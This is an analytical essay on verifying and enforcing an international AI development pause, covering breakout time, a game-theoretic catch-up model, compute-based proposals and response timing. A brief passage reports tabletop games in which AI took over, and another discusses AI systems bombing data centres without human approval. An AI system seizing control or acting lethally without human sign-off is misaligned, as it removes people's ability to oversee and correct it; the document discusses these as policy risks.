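*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes setting the limit low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. It argues for a margin this long because estimates can be wrong, and it would be better to find that three years is really one than that one year is really four months. It also proposes that the authority running the pause lower the limit whenever someone releases a better algorithm, if necessary by ordering the destruction of existing models. Without such adjustments, a three-year margin would shrink to 90 days in about 29 months at the historical rate.

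### Catching up with a paused leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a related problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Two countries agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead, but the other, the follower, secretly continues. Gan calculates the follower's catch-up time, meaning how long it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. This includes time for research and perhaps several training runs, so it isn't the length of a single run.

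The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. If its own research adds a to its capability each month and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap G, its speed is a + δG. If a stays constant, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG / a) / δ.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes because the follower has less left to copy. The follower therefore takes longer to catch a paused leader than the leader's original head start would suggest.

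Gan takes the main figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. With a six-month lead, these figures imply that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Nobody has measured either number directly. Under the simpler formula above, diffusion's share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

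The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips, which they may use to run existing models. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Because research has diminishing returns, four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. If the follower started cheating a year later, its own research would therefore go twice as fast.

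The leader can respond by restarting its own development. It stays ahead if detecting the cheating and restarting together take less time than the follower needs to catch up. This is again the condition D + R < T, but T is now the catch-up time instead of the training time. The leader is also safe if the pause is due to end before the follower can catch up. The last column of the table shows how soon the leader must detect the cheating if it needs two months to restart.

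| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Catch-up time | Latest useful detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 8.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 6.6 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 3.7 |

Monitoring that finds cheating within ten months would be just fast enough at the start of the agreement but too slow a year later. The gap between the two countries' best models would look the same at both times, so it is a poor guide to how much time remains.

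Catch-up time takes almost two years to halve, whereas the time needed for a single run halves in eight months. The extra chips speed up only the follower's own research, which at first supplies less than a fifth of its progress.

Restarting should also be faster than most past responses to arms control violations, because the leader doesn't need anyone's agreement. In the North Korean case, 14 months passed between the formal finding and the first penalty, which is longer than the catch-up time even at the start of the pause.

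### The critical window

For an agreement to work, cheating must be detected in time, and each country must also prefer keeping the agreement to cheating and think the monitoring is worth its cost. In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and an open race is worth 1. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race.

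Suppose monitoring would expose a cheat at an average rate of f times a month, and the window for catching it is w months. The chance that the cheat escapes is e^(−fw). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−fw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−fw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires f × w to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring.

In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × f. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from restraint instead of racing, so f can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 a month. Dividing 0.383 by this figure gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the real window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

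The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months of the pause. Until then, both countries can prefer to join the agreement and keep it. At month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with a payoff of 0.699, less than the 1 it would get from racing. *AI 2040* has a five-year pause, so under these assumptions the pause would need better terms to survive.

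A delay in restarting uses up part of the window, so each month of delay moves the last workable date about four months earlier. A one-month delay moves it from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If the delay exceeded about five months, the agreement couldn't work even at the start.

The cost of monitoring matters even more. Doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning, while halving it extends the agreement to month 31.8. A country that cheated at that point could not catch up before a planned 36-month pause ended. Gan also considers a promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research, which extends the agreement to month 25.5 because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries.

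These dates assume only that cheating isn't worth the risk, so it could still succeed. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection until it had caught up. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, the leader's chance of finding the cheating in time would be only about 49% at the start. Governments that wanted a 90% chance would need about 3.5 times that much monitoring. A state that feared a catastrophe from one successful violation probably wouldn't accept these odds, so it would consider the agreement unsafe well before month 18.9.

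### More equal rivals

In the main example, the follower depends heavily on copying. Its own research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If it did more of its own research, it would catch up sooner, because research, unlike copying, doesn't slow down as the gap closes. In the table, the leader is still six months ahead, but the follower relies less on copying.

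| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research capacity relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| none | 71% | 6.0 | never |
| none | 100% | 4.4 | never |

Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. At the standard cost, the agreement could start only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead. If the follower had half the leader's compute, a lead of 7.3 months would be enough. If the cost of monitoring were halved, even the six-month lead would be enough at the start, because the critical window would be only 3.45 months.

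If the countries have equally capable AI, a country that cheats moves ahead immediately, so catch-up time is zero. Gan then asks how large a lead would be decisive and how long a secret project would take to build it. If a decisive lead equals the progress that would have taken six months at full speed at the start of the pause, the agreement never works. If it equals nine months of such progress, the agreement can last until month 5.7, and if it equals 12, until month 12.4.

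The leader might cheat as well. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to detect this and respond, but the leader's extra chips would also help it cheat. If a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive after the amount of progress that would initially have taken 12 months, the follower's window shrinks faster than the leader's, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

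### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of the model's values for survival and for control over AI, and describes the other national values as illustrative. In the main example, each country would get half the control after an open race. If the leader would get 55%, the follower has less to gain from restraint, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9.

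How long the agreement lasts also depends on the assumed danger of racing. The main example puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if both countries race, while Gan's simulation of the underlying scenario puts it at 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than answer cheating, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement works only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario where racing carries a 28% risk, the countries gain less from restraint, and the agreement fails after about three days.

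The assumption about compute is harder to reconcile with a treaty that tracks chips. Gan assumes the secret project's compute grows as fast as the leader's, doubling every six months. That could happen if the follower used chips in declared data centres without inspectors noticing. But if inspectors track every new chip, a hidden stock stays the same size or shrinks. If the follower's research capacity doesn't grow, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months throughout the pause. Gan's proof that the window must eventually close depends on the follower's research capacity growing.

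The main example therefore combines two different kinds of violator. A project with 1.7% of the leader's compute resembles one using hidden chips, while one whose compute doubles every six months resembles a whole national industry. China's industry has much more compute than the project in the example. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection from 2025, implies a world total of roughly 19 million then. A follower with about a tenth of the leader's compute would fall between the second and third rows of the table above, and the agreement would last about six months.

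Compute may also grow more slowly than Gan assumes. In the same forecast, the world's total compute grows 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, compared with Gan's fourfold. A rough recalculation with the slower growth moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to about month 30.

Another uncertainty is how much extra compute speeds up research. In Gan's model, ten times as much compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, while the AI Futures Project's best guess is six times as fast. At the higher figure, the growing stock of chips would shorten the catch-up time more quickly, and the last workable date would be around month 13.

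Gan also assumes that findings are always true and that everyone believes them. False alarms would make responses riskier and probably slower. But the model covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expected to keep renewing an agreement would have more reason to comply.

The model's most serious limitation is that catching up may not give the follower a lasting advantage. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen level after a year, but then it has nothing left to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be. When the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts, at month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that cheating would not be decisive in this case if the goal were to get there first. The calculated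 dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a military advantage.

If a treaty is meant only to prevent AI well beyond the leader's frozen level, other states have longer to detect and respond than Gan's catch-up time, because a slow follower must first catch up and then advance on its own.

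## Proposals to slow a violator or speed the response

States can keep an agreement workable for longer by making a forbidden training run take more time (T), detecting it sooner (D) or responding faster (R). The main proposals for lengthening T differ on whether the world should have fewer AI chips or many more.

### Fewer hidden chips and slower research

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose intelligence agencies and police would search for existing AI chips and bring them into monitored buildings. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices. Anyone training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission and could use only approved methods. If the search found 90% of a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP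 on the remaining 1,000 would take nearly eight years instead of 289 days.

The draft states its limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters both in 16-bit speed and in Total Processing Performance. An owner could leave three of Nvidia's Rubin chips unmonitored under the first measure, but only one under the second. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, one Rubin would need about four and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP, nearly as long as 16 H100s at 16 bits. Inspectors who used Total Processing Performance would therefore keep the limit about as strict as intended.

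If algorithms kept improving, T would still shrink, and so would the largest cluster that states could safely leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, which would reduce that cluster from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. They therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

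Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for states to check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. These checks would become less reliable as AI systems took over research. The researchers acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring.

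### Plan A: more chips under supervision

Plan A, the policy in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would allow far more chips. Daniel Kokotajlo explains it in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. After a short pause, companies would continue building monitored data centres and training larger models, while regulators slowed the adoption of new algorithms. Research data centres would publish their activity logs in real time, but customers' conversations would stay private.

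According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the scenario caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000, one ten-thousandth as many. If each tenfold cut in compute slows research sixfold, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the covert project would do research about 1,300 times more slowly than a project using the whole American stock. Nobody has tested the estimate over such a wide range.

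The hidden project could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days, but Plan A makes the resulting model less valuable because legal projects would have much better ones. That helps if the main fear is that a violator will overtake its rivals, but much less if the hidden model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

Kokotajlo says governments could also adjust the speed of legal projects to stay ahead of a suspected covert one. The legal projects couldn't speed up too much, since the covert project would probably steal many of their advances. He adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's leading companies to reach it in months. This is a good argument for slowing those companies, but it doesn't show that Plan A is the best way to do it.

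### The "dry tinder" objection

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the huge legal stock of chips would make any collapse of the deal more dangerous. He compares the deal to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures.

In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. For an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030, the table shows how long it would take if the deal failed later. It gives results for Davidson's assumption, the AI Futures Project's best guess, and both ends of the project's 80% interval.

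| Speed-up from ten times the compute | If the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (low end) | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5-fold (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6-fold (best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8-fold (high end) | 6 days | 2 hours |

Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use. A state that left the deal could adopt all of them at once.

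The shortest estimates are probably too short. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that more chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give results. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that people would know more about making AI safe by then, and that an intelligence explosion doesn't automatically go as fast as possible. But even 30 days would have been too short for most responses in the history of arms control.

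Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's with less risk of war. New chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. If the deal failed, each side could use these powers to return the world to roughly the amount of compute it had before. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres. Kokotajlo expects that other countries would volunteer in return for money and influence.

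Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a state would carry out the threat. A state that destroyed a violator's data centres would lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that discourages attack in nuclear deterrence would here discourage the state from punishing the violator. To stop the violator from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by 2040 would make up most of the physical economy, and its rival would do the same in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because both countries would keep some older chips safe from destruction but America would have far more of them. Davidson estimates that China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

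Kokotajlo replies that the high cost is intentional, because it should stop governments from destroying data centres over a trade dispute but leave them willing to do so over something worse. He concedes that they might hold back if the violator's AI seemed likely to be safe, but says the world would still have gained several years to prepare. This answers the claim that Plan A is worse than having no deal, but it doesn't show that the threat would stop a violator.

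Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they changed their minds, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. Better software, however, would spread to hidden projects and shorten their training runs. He suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, or only on hardware that covert projects don't have.

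Kokotajlo prefers more compute because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and a safer method might need ten times as much compute. He still says he would be very happy with a version that banned new data centres. The AI Futures Project also suggests studying a version of Plan A that limits compute instead of algorithms, partly because governments could enforce it more easily.

A limit on compute has its own risks. Kokotajlo describes a tabletop game in which the players restricted compute but couldn't see how anyone used it. They made little progress on safety in several years. A new government then lifted the limits, and AI took over. He thinks something similar happened in about two of the ten or so games that began with a Plan A agreement.

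### Dismantling the chip industry

Governments could go further and destroy the means of making AI chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines, and dispersing the engineers. The reader expects that if the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate a decade or more. They chose to keep existing chips so that people could continue using today's AI, and hope that strong verification and enforcement will make up for the shorter warning.

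Dismantling would do little about chips that a state had already hidden, and would make them more important. The scenario expects about 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, so a hidden stock of 100,000 would be 0.05% of the total. If governments destroyed 99.9% of the rest, the hidden stock would be about a third of what remained. In reply to the reader, the AI Futures Project says dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but imagines a covert project making algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient by 2040. The covert project could then be a few years from automating AI research while legal AI development stood still.

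The reader thinks espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose the project and that countries willing to destroy their own factories would bomb it. A hidden AI would also have few other computers or robots to use, and building more would be hard to hide. Another commenter doubts that fear of AI would keep the great powers from cheating, since each could still gain an advantage over the other.

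Dismantling is most useful against a country that leaves the agreement openly, because the country would have to rebuild before it could train. Dismantling is riskiest before governments have found most of the hidden chips.

### Starting the clock earlier

D can end before training begins if the preparations are themselves violations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would break the agreement by having an unmonitored cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. An unreported run would become a violation at 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s reach in about seven hours, compared with 29 days to reach the cap. Other states could therefore act on evidence of hidden chips without proving how far a run had gone.

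Tracking new chips from the factory has the same advantage, because investigators can start looking for a missing chip before anyone switches it on.

Protecting whistleblowers helps most when people can report preparations too. If 50 people know about a 29-day run and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of a report early enough for a ten-day response to finish before the run ends is about 3%. If rewards and protection tripled the reporting rate, that chance would rise to 8%. If the same people also knew about the project during 90 days of preparation, the chance would be 14% at the original rate and 37% at the higher one.

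For declared sites, Kokotajlo prefers live logs to monthly audits, because a company could start a forbidden project as soon as the auditors left. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first verification equipment would cost several billion dollars, and that it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to continuous monitoring.

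Lowering the cap as algorithms improve keeps dangerous runs illegal, but gives other states less time to catch a run before it reaches the cap. If the cap fell to a third of 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 H100s would reach it in ten days instead of 29. States would have to find more of the hidden chips or work faster. Scher and colleagues would make the cap easy to change by giving the decision to a small council, initially made up of the United States and China.

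### Deciding on a response beforehand

In past disputes, governments spent much of R arguing about what a violation meant and what to do about it. Scher and colleagues propose to shorten the first argument by presuming that unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. A violator then couldn't gain time by claiming a harmless purpose, as the Soviet Union did for its Krasnoyarsk radar.

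Their draft also calls for enforcement measures agreed in advance, starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and for a process to settle disputes before states take "Protective Actions". Plan A is weaker here. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that the deal has no real procedures for making decisions. For disputes too minor to justify destroying compute, Kokotajlo expects ordinary bargaining, with threats of tariffs or other controls. Such bargaining could easily take months.

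An automatic response doesn't need a fresh agreement. If the codes that keep Plan A's chips running expired after a week, a government could stop its rival's new chips within a week by doing nothing. Snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 on the same principle. But chips that a state had hidden before the agreement wouldn't need codes. Withholding codes would punish the violator by disabling its declared data centres, but the training run on its hidden chips would continue.

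Another automatic response is a scheduled restart. The parties could agree that development will resume on a fixed date unless they renew the pause. In Gan's model, this protects the leader without proof of cheating, as long as the date comes before a cheating follower can catch up. However, it also ends the pause when everyone has complied, so it poorly suits a treaty meant to last until superintelligence is safe.

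Davidson suggests a more drastic trigger, in which highly reliable AI systems would bomb data centres on detecting a violation, without human approval. This would prevent people from hesitating, but they would also lose their last chance to notice a mistake. Suppose the trigger relied on a test that wrongly flags one honest site in a thousand, the rate Kimpson and colleagues chose for their power meters. Each check of 1,000 honest sites would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

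### A 30-day response and a 180-day response

Less drastic responses also involve a choice between speed and accuracy. Suppose a state attempts a 289-day run on 10,000 hidden H100s once every ten years on average, and such a run takes an average of a year to discover. Suppose also that one innocent site comes under serious suspicion each year, and that investigators can clear 80% of innocent sites if they have to act within 30 days, or 98% if they have 180 days. These rates are illustrative, since no such agreement has existed.

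| | 30-day response | 180-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Time in which discovery is useful | 259 days | 109 days |
| Chance of stopping a run | 51% | 26% |
| Runs stopped per 100 years | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Innocent sites punished per 100 years | 20 | 2 |

The faster response stops about 2.5 more runs and punishes 18 more innocent sites. It is better only if stopping one run prevents more harm than about seven mistakes cause. That seems likely if a mistake means switching off an innocent data centre for a few weeks and paying compensation. If it means bombing a site in a country with nuclear weapons, seven mistakes could easily do more harm than the run. If violations were ten times rarer, stopping a run would have to prevent more harm than about 70 mistakes cause.

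If states discover a 29-day training run on 1,000 chips only after it starts, the run will finish before they can stop it, whether they need 30 days to respond or 180. But if the violator needs 90 days to prepare after diverting the chips, states that can respond in 30 days have 89 days from the diversion to discover the project. States that need 180 days would have to know about it two months before the diversion.

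States could respond in two steps, taking reversible measures after 30 days and harsher ones only after a longer investigation. At a declared site, switching off the chips is reversible and stops the run. At a hidden site, the reversible measures are demands for access, trade restrictions and withheld codes, and the run continues unless the violator gives in. If it refuses, other states may have to choose between striking on incomplete evidence and letting the run finish.
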